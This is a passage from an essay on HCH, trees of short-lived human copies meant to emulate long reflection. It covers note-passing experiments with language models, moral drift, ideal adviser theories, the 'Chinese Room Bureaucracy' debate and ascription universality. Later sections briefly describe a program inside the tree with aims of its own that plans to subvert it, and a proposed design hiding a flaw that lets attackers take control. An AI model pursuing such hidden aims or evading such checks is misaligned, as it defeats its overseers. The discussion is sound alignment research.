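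The gap widened when the researchers allowed the models to think for longer than they had in training. The unbroken version soon stopped improving, while the version with hand-overs kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, which takes 30 hand-overs. Some problems took it as many as 140,000 tokens to solve. After further training with a budget of 96,000 tokens, it solved 49% of the problems from a 2024 competition for high-school students, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

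Surprisingly, discarding most of the reasoning improves the result. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that models think better in short contexts because most of their training texts are short. If so, part of the advantage comes from the model's weakness at reasoning in one long context. A person with a good memory who thinks about one question for a month may not have that weakness, in which case the comparison overstates how well hand-overs would work for her.

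A language model uses all the text in its context to produce each new token, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. With hand-overs, the context stops growing, and the work grows only in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model whose reasoning averages 96,000 tokens would take 27 months on one H100, a chip designed for AI, with an unbroken context, and seven months with hand-overs.

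At 250 words a minute, a person would need 12 minutes to read what this model carries over, which is longer than a relay player's whole turn. Models read text much faster than they write it, so the reading that used up the relay players' time takes a model very little. The models' success therefore doesn't show that a short-lived person could manage the same hand-over.

When the researchers cut the amount carried over from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 and also halved the context, the model did slightly worse. At 1,000 tokens it did clearly worse, though training still improved it. All these sizes are generous for a single competition problem, whose solution usually fits on a page or two. An inquiry that has lasted for years may have no adequate summary of that length.

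Some larger models could work this way without training. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 161 of the doctoral-level science questions right in most of its attempts with hand-overs, and 159 without them. Nobody had told the model that its text would disappear. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models learned to reason from human texts, in which people tend to restate the results they still need.

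The researchers then looked for a task that would defeat the method, and chose crosswords. A solver has to remember the words she has already found, which may be anywhere in the earlier text. On 7 × 7 grids, two untrained models did about as well with hand-overs as without. On 14 × 14 grids they did worse, although they still solved some. The task resembles the inquiries with "wide" state that worried Vaniver.

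The researchers think the models failed because the grid and the words found so far can take up more room than the carried-over text allows. But a completed 14 × 14 grid has at most 196 letters, which would easily fit. The models may have failed because they didn't know they had to copy the grid out again, and they might do much better with training or just a warning. A crossword would still be a mild case of wide state, because the grid is obviously what to copy, whereas it is much harder to tell which of a hundred half-formed objections to a moral theory a successor will need.

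### Questions without an answer key

The relay players, the small logic models and the competition solvers all worked on problems with answers somebody could check. The film reviews came closer to an ordinary matter of interpretation, but Ought still had the verdict of an expert who had read the whole text. None of these experiments tested a question like what people owe to future generations.

Delethink used correct answers to teach the model what to write down, since only notes that led to a right answer earned a reward. A moral inquiry offers no such signal. Trainers could reward notes that led later copies to a conclusion the trainers found convincing, but this would teach the writer to produce agreement, and a persuasive slogan would earn the same reward as a good argument. The template human could practise on mathematics first and hope that her skill at writing notes carried over. Delethink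 offers a little support for this, since the model kept its performance on science and programming after training only on mathematics, but those subjects also have right answers.

Researchers can test hand-overs on open questions without knowing the right answer. They could put the same moral question to a language model many times, with one unbroken context in half of the runs and repeated hand-overs in the other half, and compare the conclusions. The unbroken runs would differ among themselves, because a model's output is partly random. If the runs with hand-overs differed from the unbroken runs by no more than the unbroken runs differed from each other, the notes would have preserved whatever determined the conclusion, whether or not it was right. The test would be much harder with people, because researchers can't restart the same person, and two people who each reflect on a question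 for a month may disagree for reasons unrelated to notes.

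## Whether notes can carry a change of values

A person who reflects on morality for years may come to feel differently as well as think differently. She may lose an intuition she once relied on, acquire a new concern, or react differently to a familiar case. No copy in HCH can keep such a change, because every copy starts her day with the template human's original intuitions. If an earlier copy came to feel differently, later copies can only read about it.

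Reflection on values is harder to hand over in notes than arithmetic. A copy who reads that 351 × 5019 is 1,761,669 has no prior feeling that the answer must be something else, but she probably does have one when she reads that she has been wrong about what she owes to strangers. She can't simply dismiss that feeling, because in reflective equilibrium a person's principles have to fit her considered judgments, so her reaction is part of the evidence.

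### Copy 41 still feels the pull

Suppose the template human feels that distance weakens her duties to strangers. She would ruin a $100 pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but she feels free to ignore an appeal for $100 that would save a child on another continent. A chain of copies is considering whether she is right.

Copy 37 lists the other differences between the two cases. At the pond, the template human can see the child, she is sure that her help will work, and nobody else is there. Copy 38 imagines a child thousands of miles away whom she can see on a screen. Only she has a button that is certain to save the child, and pressing it costs $100. She feels as strongly bound to help as she does at the pond. Copy 39 imagines a child drowning nearby but out of sight, with fifty other people equally able to help and no certainty that help will work, and she feels less bound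 to help. Copy 40 spends her day on these cases and concludes that distance only seemed to matter because it usually comes with the other differences, and by evening she feels this too.

Copy 41 reads a page about all this in two minutes. Her task is to say how the template human should divide some money between victims of a flood in the next town and victims of a flood abroad that is the same in every way except distance. She follows copy 40's argument and finds no mistake in it, but she still feels that the next town comes first.

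She could defer to copy 40, divide the money equally and go on to the next question. If copy 40 was right, this is the fastest way to make progress, because nobody has to repeat copy 40's day of work. But if later copies also defer, then after a hundred hand-overs the notes may contain a hundred moral conclusions, none of which feels true to the person reading them.

Copy 41 could instead reopen the question. If copy 40 left her the cases in the order that changed copy 40's own mind, copy 41 may well react the same way, since both started from the same mental state. She would then have the conviction as well as the conclusion. But if reliving one change of mind takes half an hour, a copy with an eight-hour day can relive at most 16, and doing so would leave no time for anything new. A continuous thinker can keep hundreds of such changes without renewing them every morning.

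Reopening a question can also lead to endless cycling. Copy 41 may decide that distance matters after all, and copy 42 may find the button example compelling and reverse her. Suppose every copy reopens the question, overturning "distance doesn't matter" 20% of the time and "distance matters" 30% of the time. In the long run, the notes will say "distance doesn't matter" on 60% of days, and the final answer will depend on which copy is last.

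Or copy 41 could record the disagreement, noting that she can't fault the argument but still feels the pull. This is honest, and her successors will know to treat the conclusion as provisional. But a long list of such remarks adds little, since they all come from the same person. A tree can explore both sides of each disagreement separately, but ten unresolved disagreements give 1,024 combinations. The copies can drop any disagreements that won't affect the final answer. For the rest, a later copy will eventually face the same choice between deferring and reopening.

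### Accepting a conclusion without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, which people often confuse. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes his definitions. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. People can't choose their beliefs at will, but they can decide what to accept.

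In one of Alston's examples, a philosopher weighs the arguments about free will and finds that they favour libertarianism, the view that people's choices are free in a sense incompatible with determinism. The philosopher defends this view and draws conclusions from it, but is too impressed by the opposing arguments to feel sure of it. Copy 41 is in a similar position if she defers to copy 40. She can accept that distance doesn't matter as soon as she reads the notes, but she can't decide to believe it.

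Acceptance is enough for many purposes. On Alston's account, someone who accepts a claim will tend to affirm it, reason from it and act on it much as a believer would, though with less assurance. Copy 41 also has grounds for accepting this claim. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance is distinct from belief but rests on it, and copy 41 believes that copy 40 was honest and careful, because she knows how she would have spent that day herself. Few people know that much about an expert they defer to, though copy 40 also had all of copy 41's blind spots.

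The problem appears when a later copy meets a new case. Suppose copy 55 has to judge whether a rich country may spend a billion dollars protecting its own coast when the same money would protect more people abroad. No earlier copy has considered this, so she consults her intuitions, which are the template human's, and concludes that the country may put its own people first. This considered judgment conflicts with the principle she accepted from the notes. Someone who had stopped feeling that distance matters might have seen no conflict. Although the hand-overs have changed the principles, each copy still judges new cases with the template's intuitions, so the old disagreement can come back every time.

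Such a tree has probably not reached reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls held that people must revise their judgments "with conviction and confidence", and copy 41 can't do that. David Lewis thought that there is no real equilibrium while our theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". By that standard, the tree has not settled the question of distance, even if its notes are consistent.

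Continuous thinkers often fail Lewis's standard too. Many people conclude that they should care equally about distant strangers but never come to feel that way, though they at least have years in which their feelings might change. A more reasonable test for HCH would be whether a copy with time to relive the argument would come to believe its conclusion. A tree could check this by having a few copies spend their whole day on the argument. If they regularly ended the day convinced, later copies could accept the conclusion knowing that they could come to believe it. Regular failure to convince them would be a reason to suspect the notes.

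Alston adds that there are limits to what people can accept. The philosopher in his example could not accept that human beings are unconscious automata, given how the arguments look to someone in that position. So copies may also refuse a conclusion that is very far from the template human's outlook, even if a long-lived thinker would have reached it in small steps and believed each one.

### When a fresh reader notices drift

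The copies are sometimes right to resist a change of values. A continuous thinker can change a great deal without noticing, because she compares her present view with last month's rather than with the one she began with. Suppose that each month she gives strangers' suffering 1% less weight than the month before, perhaps because she has got used to reading about it. No single month's change is large enough to worry her, but after ten years she gives their suffering only 30% of its original weight.

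A copy who read "count a stranger's suffering at 30%" would object at once. She still has the reactions the thinker started with, so she can compare them directly with the latest notes. The thinker could reread her old diary, but she would read it with her changed feelings, and her earlier self might strike her as sentimental.

Some philosophers want initial judgments to play this role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin holds that a person's initial commitments have a presumption in their favour. Without it, a set of beliefs might fit together only because the person had ignored whatever didn't fit. Michael DePaul, by contrast, gives initial judgments no priority, so a person may undergo something like a conversion and end with moral beliefs that have little connection to her old ones.

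A fresh copy is a strong safeguard if Elgin is right, but an obstacle if DePaul is. Suppose the template human starts out convinced that animal suffering doesn't count, and a good argument persuades copy 200 that it does. Copy 201 starts with the original conviction, so this change will alarm her as much as the 30% rule would. She is reacting to how far the notes have moved from her starting point, so her alarm can't distinguish a mistake from an improvement.

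To tell these apart, someone has to look at how the view changed. Thomas Scanlon similarly recommends that two people who have reached different equilibria find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. A tree that keeps its full record can do this well. One copy compares the first view with the latest, and if the difference is large, others examine the hand-overs in between. For animals, they would find an argument they could assess, while for the 30% rule they might find 120 small reductions and no reason for any of them. Checking each step alone could miss the problem with the 30% rule, since a reduction of 1% looks harmless.

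### Advisers who have lived other lives

Philosophers have faced a related problem in trying to define what is good for a person. People often don't know enough to see that what they want would harm them. So Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of herself would want her to want. Accounts like this are called ideal adviser theories. The adviser has to know what very different lives would be like, and critics doubted that anyone could learn this and still be a suitable judge.

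David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concluded that the approach was unworkable. His argument assumes that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, not by reading a report, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006) describes two ways an adviser might try to get this experience. In the "serial" version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. But then the assassination of President Kennedy would shock her only in the first life that included it, so she wouldn't experience the later ones as the person living them would.

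In the "amnesia" version, the adviser forgets everything before each new life and regains all her memories at the end. Campbell compares this to waking from a dream that had seemed real and remembering it vividly. Sobel objected that recalling a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it, so she might still misjudge it. He also thought the process might drive her insane.

HCH is close to the amnesia version without its last step, because no copy ever gets back the memories of earlier days. So nobody has to risk her sanity by holding a thousand remembered lives in mind. But Sobel's objection that reports are inadequate for some lives applies fully to HCH, because the tree depends entirely on reports.

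Sobel's "too many voices" objection also applies. A person's informed views change over time, so she has many possible advisers who disagree, and it isn't clear which of them to follow. Copies 40 and 41 disagree in this way. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a parliament, an idea taken from Nick Bostrom, in which simulated versions of the person who had developed along different paths would vote and bargain with one another. In a parliament of copies, members who had read only the notes would all lean toward the template human's views and vote together. To represent copy 40's view fairly, some of them would first have to spend the day as she did.

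Several replies to Sobel also support the case for notes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, denied that people always judge a life correctly once they have lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he wouldn't want an adviser to treat that as a reason to give it to him. He preferred to judge possible future experiences by his current values. A copy who reads about a change of heart without undergoing it does roughly this. She is protected from convictions that work like an addiction, though she may also miss convictions worth having.

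Anton Tupa's reply goes further, according to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*. Tupa thinks that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important way. If he is right, good notes could be enough. In the same post, gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and points out that it needs an adviser who never makes mistakes. Nobody expects that of HCH, so it could still work even if some understanding is lost between copies.

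How serious the loss is depends on the question. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) holds that the adviser is given information so that she accurately understands what each option would be like. One of its examples is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. Reading "you would love pineapple" in a note gives her a reason to try it, but doesn't make her like it. Copy 40's argument about distance mostly concerns which features of a case matter, and copy 41 can work that out from a page of examples. If copy 40 had instead learned how it feels to devote one's life to strangers, a page would convey much less.

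Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about (summarised in a review by Norlin, 1995). To understand the person's options, an adviser may need feelings that the person lacks, such as empathy for friends hurt by the person's bluntness. The person may then see no reason to care what this adviser wants for them. Norlin compares the person to someone who hates chocolate and gets advice from an imaginary self who is obsessed with it.

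This is less of a problem for HCH than for a deliberator who has reflected for ten thousand years, because each copy has at most a day of experience beyond the template human's and cares about nearly the same things. But a conclusion can rest on thousands of earlier ones, each written by someone very like the template human, and she may still have no inclination to care about it when she reads it.

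Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. The adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either. A tree can give the two lives to different copies. But the copy who compares their reports has the template human's personality, so she has a stable point of view but appreciates each life only partially.

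Norlin replied that these arguments work only against accounts that require complete information, not against an account based on everything the person is capable of knowing. HCH is closer to the second kind. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to a different part of Rosati's case. Rosati had argued that such accounts identify a person with her current motives, when she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts those ideals among the person's motives. So if the template human already wishes she cared more about distant strangers, copy 41 can defer to copy 40 for a reason of her own, despite the pull.

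L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience, published mostly in the 2010s, concerns choices such as whether to have a child. Paul argues that a person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for her, and that it may change what she most wants. So she can't choose in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and judging which she would prefer. Friends who are parents can describe the change, but she still won't know what it would be like for her.

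Copies are worse off than a friend listening to her, because nobody in the tree has had the experience either. Raising a child or grieving for a parent takes far longer than the day a copy lives. The template human may have done these things before the inquiry began, in which case every copy remembers them, but the tree can't add new experiences of this kind. A deliberator who spent a thousand years alone in a simulated study would lack much the same experiences, so HCH resembles her most closely when her views would have changed through argument.

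### Whether the process settles

Suppose each copy defers only partly to the notes she receives. Each day's argument moves her one unit further from the template human's starting view, but her original intuitions then pull her a tenth of the way back. If the notes she receives are a distance x from the starting view, the notes she passes on are at 0.9(x + 1). The first copy gets to 0.9, the second to 1.71 and the fiftieth to about 8.95, and no later copy reaches 9. If the intuitions pulled each copy back by only a hundredth, the limit would be 99, and if copies deferred completely, there would be no limit.

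The example shows how an inquiry can settle without having finished. The copies stop at 9 because a day's argument and a day's resistance cancel out there. Where they stop depends on how stubborn the template human is, not on whether distance matters. The example is simplified, since moral views don't lie along a line and a good argument may weaken the resistance itself.

Even without hand-overs, nobody has shown that a person's reflection can end in only one set of views. Reflection is meant to reach an equilibrium, in which her principles and judgments fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worries that this equilibrium may drift, because she can change her mind when no relevant fact has changed, and that more than one equilibrium may be open to her at a given time. Rawls accepted that the outcome might depend on the judgments she started with and on the course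 of her reflection. One experiment found that the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that expertise in the topic didn't reduce the effect.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated the process. Each case in their model is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. With five features there are 32 cases and 128 possible equilibria. Simulated reasoners went through the cases one at a time, and some cases came with an intuition. When an intuition conflicted with the reasoner's principle, the reasoner could drop the intuition, postpone the case, move the central case or adjust the limit.

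Groups of ten reasoners who had little in common at the start reached almost ten different equilibria on average. Sharing a starting principle reduced the disagreement. But even reasoners who also had the same intuitions and considered the cases in the same order could reach different equilibria, because they resolved some conflicts differently and each choice affected later ones. More intuitions led to more disagreement, since they created more conflicts to resolve.

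A tree without randomness returns a single answer, but a different order of cases might have led it to another. A tree can at least test for this by giving one branch the flood first and another the button first, then comparing where they end up. A continuous thinker can't run this test, because it can't meet the same cases for the first time in a new order. If the branches disagree, copies can look for the hand-over where they diverged.

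Campbell is more optimistic about agreement, but on a narrower question. He argues that fully informed judges would rank a person's possible lives in roughly the same order if they considered only how satisfying each was from the inside. The satisfaction is already part of the experience, so the judges only have to recognise it. This is no reason to expect the copies to agree about duties to strangers unless there is also a fact about those duties for them to recognise.

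The simulation ended partly because Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed it to. Once a reasoner had classified a case, the verdict was final, and a postponed case came back without its intuition. HCH has no way to remove an intuition. Copy 40 can tell her successors to ignore it, but they will all still have it.

The first is easier to imitate. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point to courts, where judges try to keep their rulings consistent with earlier decisions. Copies could adopt a rule that a question may be reopened only for a consideration that isn't already in the record. Copy 41's pull would not qualify, since copy 40 felt it too and wrote about it. The rule would stop the cycling over distance, but it would favor whichever conclusion came first.

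If different rules lead to different answers, it matters what makes one rule better than another. David Enoch argues that improving a procedure makes sense only if the procedure tracks something independent of itself. People charge a watch's battery, for example, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the tree concluded were right by definition, there would be no reason to prefer one rule over another. Sobel answers that better information gives people a more accurate understanding of their options, which is reason enough to prefer a rule that provides it. By his standard, a rule that gives some copies time to relive an old argument is better than one that only makes them obey its conclusion.

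The copies could also choose their own rules, as in a proposal called HRH ("Humans Reflecting on HRH"). In each round, a person receives information about the world and a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers. After deliberating, she produces a better utility function and a better procedure for the next round. The new procedure may involve different methods, experiments or a different person in charge.

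The argument for HRH is that no reflection process available to people could be much better. If someone could think of a better one, the people inside HRH could think of it too and switch to it. But this assumes that they would recognise it as better. They can judge it only by their current standards, and they might just as easily adopt a worse procedure by mistake, which would then govern every later choice. The proposal has no guarantee of convergence to human values, and its author has acknowledged that the reflection might oscillate forever.

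HRH would give copy 40 new ways to deal with her successor. She could arrange for the next person to have a month instead of a day. She could ask to continue the inquiry herself, which would turn the tree back into one long-lived thinker. Or she could hand over to somebody who has never felt that distance matters. This last option would end the disagreement without anyone having shown that copy 41 was wrong. If copy 40 had made the mistake, the new person would be less likely to notice it, and so would any successor the new person chose.

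## When copies carry out steps they do not understand

Copy 41 disagreed with notes that she had read and understood. Other copies may not understand their work well enough to disagree with it, like those who worked out 1011 + 1 without knowing that they were adding. If a tree reached a moral conclusion by the same method, the copies would have no say in it, because they would not know that they were working on a moral question.

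In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined doing such work himself. He is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. The story might be about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the question might be whether the man ate it. Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know the story mentions a hamburger. He also answers questions about English stories, by reading and thinking about them, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good.

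Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not know what the symbols meant. Philosophers still disagree about this, but most of the critics grant the point that matters for HCH, which is that the man himself doesn't understand.

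A crowd can also carry out a task that none of its members understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium. For four hours, each student does small calculations on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes the results on. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. A student who would have objected to the sentence could not have known they were helping to translate it.

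### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what the tree would look like in practice, before any AI had learned to imitate it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, but none of them has a picture of the whole. In 2018, Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's example, and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

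Yudkowsky used Searle's room to make a point about values rather than understanding. He argued that a person's good intentions can affect only what she understands. If the room sends out restaurant orders in Chinese, the man inside can't make them reflect his own taste in food. In the same way, many kind people could operate the parts of a Turing machine without making its output kind. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which departures would make things better.

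Well-meaning workers can go wrong in this way even when no Turing machine is involved. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know what the number is for, increases it by counting every view three times. The operator earns nothing extra, although each group did what it was asked to do.

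Yudkowsky's main example was Hessian-free optimization. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make some measure of error as small as possible. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its error is 2(w − 3)². At w = 5 the slope of the error is 8, and at w = 5.001 it is 8.004. The slope has changed by 0.004 over a distance of 0.001, so the curvature, or second derivative, is 4. Dividing the slope at w = 5 by the curvature gives 2, and reducing w by 2 brings it to 3, where the error is zero. For a network with a million weights, the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out this table by measuring the curvature only in the directions it needs.

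A copy who knows only arithmetic could follow a list of instructions to carry out the one-weight example, subtracting two slopes, dividing twice and subtracting again. But Yudkowsky asked how such copies could invent the method, since they couldn't learn calculus in a day. If they did produce it, he thought they would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. They couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil, because they wouldn't understand the method or the plans that relied on it.

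The objection depends on how little each worker can learn. Yudkowsky believed that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

### Human transistors

Zhu turned the worry into a five-step argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The argument uses the problem of working out how to upload a human mind and run it 10,000 times as fast.

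1. However the copies divide this problem, it takes at least as much general reasoning as a competent scientist does in a year.
2. This reasoning requires them to accumulate new knowledge and combine it into further discoveries.
3. It therefore ends up running on a "virtual machine" whose parts are people, or "human transistors".
4. Nobody can make such a machine safe without knowing how to make artificial reasoning safe in general.
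5. So the copies either recognise the danger and don't do the reasoning, or do it anyway and risk a catastrophe.

Zhu compared the copies to ants and the machine to a very complicated ant colony. Zhu's FAQ uses the same comparison to explain how people who don't know calculus might build a rocket. They would keep accumulated knowledge in a shared memory and act as workers for "a higher-level cognitive system". Zhu was unsure how this would work in detail.

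The third step is the weakest. It assumes that no copy can absorb enough of the accumulated knowledge to build on it, and Zhu withdrew that assumption for copies who live about a week.

Zhu first wrote about decomposing "the task of emulating" a year of reasoning by someone as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Christiano called this a type error, because the copies decompose the problem being reasoned about. For example, they might ask how to preserve brain tissue, how finely to scan it and which of its features affect thought. None of these questions corresponds to a day in one scientist's year, and no copy has to continue another's train of thought. Zhu corrected the wording but still had the same worry.

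Christiano's reply is a good one if the aim is to upload a mind, because a working upload is a success whoever designed it and however they did it. But it undercuts the idea that the tree emulates one long-running deliberator. Anyone who wants to know what a particular person would conclude after 20 years of reflection does want to reproduce those 20 years. If copies of her decompose the question of what people owe to future generations, they may reach a good answer, but they would need a further reason to think she would have reached it too.

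Vaniver objected that the copies' values might make no difference. Suppose a tree searches through plans for spending a town's flood money. The copies at the bottom score each plan by the number of houses it would rebuild, and every copy above them returns the highest score she receives. A copy who receives scores of 70 and 40 returns 70 whether she is kind or callous, as long as she does her job. The outcome then depends on whether this kind of search is suitable and whether the scoring rule is good. Vaniver complained that Christiano had only moved the problem of alignment into the design of the procedure, where it looked just as hard as before.

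Yudkowsky had similarly argued that search improves the play of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because the rules of Go determine who has won. A player that could only consult its own opinion repeatedly would have no way to tell whether its moves were getting better. Christiano agreed that the tree can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as she likes, but he expected even short-lived people to converge on good enough answers eventually.

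Moral questions have no rule like the one that decides a game of Go, so in practice some copies would have to judge the plans. A kind copy and a callous one would then pass different scores up the tree. Vaniver's conclusion holds only where a fixed rule determines the scores. A tree's answer can depend on the values of the copies who assigned the scores, even if millions of other copies only compare them.

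### Where the safety is supposed to come from

Christiano said that a system goes wrong because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing, and that his argument had never relied on good parts adding up to a good whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them into more capable ones without introducing any, and repeat. One commenter answered that there is always some pressure towards harmful optimization, even between ordinary employers and employees. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal and that he had not claimed to have achieved it. He listed several possible sources, including goals that occasionally arise in a person's behaviour and the copies' deliberate search for better answers.

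Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies can carry out harmful optimization, and that "then we're back to square one". For example, the copies might adopt a theory only because its predictions keep coming true, and the theory might turn out to be a program with aims of its own. He argued that such a program would have to think about how to subvert the tree, and that the copies could detect the plan if they could divide up the work of understanding those thoughts. He expected this check to require only searches easier than the one that produced the theory, so it wouldn't need an endless series of further checks. But this assumes that copies can understand complicated reasoning by dividing it up, which Yudkowsky and Zhu doubted.

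Another commenter pointed out that companies also produce work that no employee fully understands, yet usually go only moderately wrong. The commenter thought this was because executives have a rough idea of the whole, and suggested that a hierarchy of agents could have the same advantage. The top copy could get an overview from the replies she receives, although she has only a day to learn what an executive has years to learn about a company.

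William Saunders looked for safety in the instructions the workers follow rather than in their own good sense. In the common picture of HCH, workers hired online each get a short question and think about it sensibly. Saunders found it hard to trust that such a crowd wouldn't eventually hand control to some unsafe process, perhaps by accident. In another version, a team of safety researchers writes a manual for breaking up questions, tests it and trains the workers to follow it. The trained workers are then a compressed form of a table of questions and responses that would be too long to write down. In the same way, a trained translator can give the German for any ten-word English sentence, though nobody could list all the translations. Saunders also considered a written table with instructions for answering each of 100 million questions. At one minute per entry, one person working eight hours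 every day would need about 570 years to write it.

The manual makes safety depend on the people who designed it. Wei Dai objected that this gives up part of the appeal of Christiano's approach, that researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but noted that people can do things a table can't, such as notice a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant to ask.

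If the copies only apply the manual, their answers mostly reflect the judgment of whoever wrote it. The template human could write the manual herself before the inquiry begins. Every answer would then follow from her views about how to reason, but she would have formed those views before seeing the questions, and the copies who did see them would just be following her rules.

Evan Hubinger has proposed a more direct remedy, which is to tell the copies not to run arbitrary Turing machines. A tree that obeyed would be "just a bunch of humans", and he thinks there is a strong case that such a group would be aligned. One reader answered that human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another remarked that strict enough instructions can make any tree safe, for instance by allowing it to answer only simple arithmetic questions.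 Hubinger agreed, and said his claim was that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be unsafe.

Hubinger's instruction removes the main argument for the claim that the tree can think of anything a long-lived person could. Zhu supported that claim by calling a person universal if she can carry out any Turing machine's steps by reflection, and Hubinger's proofs about HCH have the copies simulate a Turing machine. If the copies are not allowed to do this, the proofs no longer apply to them. One can then only hope that people can break hard problems into pieces they understand. Nobody has proved that they can, and experiments have tested it only on fairly small tasks.

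The instruction is also hard to obey. A copy who receives "Tape 1010, head on square 3, carry" can't tell whether she is helping with a sum or running a program that somebody hid in the input. She could refuse any step until she knows what it is for, but this stricter rule would also block some harmless calculations, since the purpose of one step in a long proof or simulation may make sense only to someone who has studied the rest.

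### Knowing what a computation knows

One option is to forbid such computations. Another is to let the tree run them if it understands them well enough, and ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to define "well enough". *Towards formalizing universality* starts with the question of what a program can be said to believe. If a program prints 1 when its input is 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number had not been prime, it is reasonable to ascribe to the program the belief that 113,327 is prime. The tree's beliefs are simpler to find out, because anyone can ask it.

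The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. Christiano does this from the point of view of an outside judge. Let E stand for the judge's expectations, E¹ for the tree's and E² for the program's. The tree's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

The condition is that, whatever the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs, the judge's best estimate of X equals the judge's best guess at the tree's estimate. Suppose the tree gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the program gives 40%. A judge who hears both figures should still say 70%. If hearing the program's figure would lower the judge's estimate to 60%, the program's figure reflects information that the tree missed, and the tree fails the condition.

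A tree is ascription universal if it passes for every quantity, every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, and every computation. No tree of a fixed size can pass for every computation, because there are always more sophisticated ones. Christiano therefore lets the size of the tree depend on the computation, and hopes the tree would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation.

In one of Christiano's examples, a program simulates a room atom by atom, and two people, Alice and Bob, are in the room. Copies could run the simulation by each working out where one atom goes next. They would complete it correctly but be unable to say whether Alice had just lied to Bob, even though it might be possible to work that out from the positions of the atoms. To answer, the tree would need a hypothesis about which patterns of atoms correspond to people, words and facial expressions, which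 Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. Copies could test one by checking whether it also explained other things they knew about the room. Christiano hoped that finding a bridging hypothesis wouldn't be much harder than finding the laws of physics that the simulation uses.

Christiano was more worried about methods that work for no reason a person can see. In his example, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. The entries must satisfy constraints and maximize one mathematical quantity, and the number in the corner is the forecast. If the forecasts were consistently good, the rest of the table would probably contain useful information too, but the tree would have to work out what each row represented. Christiano thought a very careful reasoner might manage this, but he called his explanation of how "pretty speculative".

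Ascription universality would address much of Yudkowsky's objection. Suppose the copies run a program that proposes a computer design with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take control. If the program can be said to believe the flaw will work, an ascription universal tree has that information too and can reject the design. Individual copies may still not know what they are computing, but the program would have no knowledge that the tree as a whole lacks.

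Knowing a program's conclusion is different from agreeing with it. A good biographer can describe her subject's beliefs without sharing them. Similarly, the tree might correctly report that a program running inside it ranks one moral theory above all others, while the template human might find that ranking absurd.

### The replacement test

One way to test whether a conclusion depends on the copies' judgment is to ask whether it would change if a different careful person filled their role. The philosopher David Cole used a similar idea against Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast. His memories, beliefs and personality don't affect the answers, apart from his willingness to work hard. Cole inferred that if anyone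 in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle.

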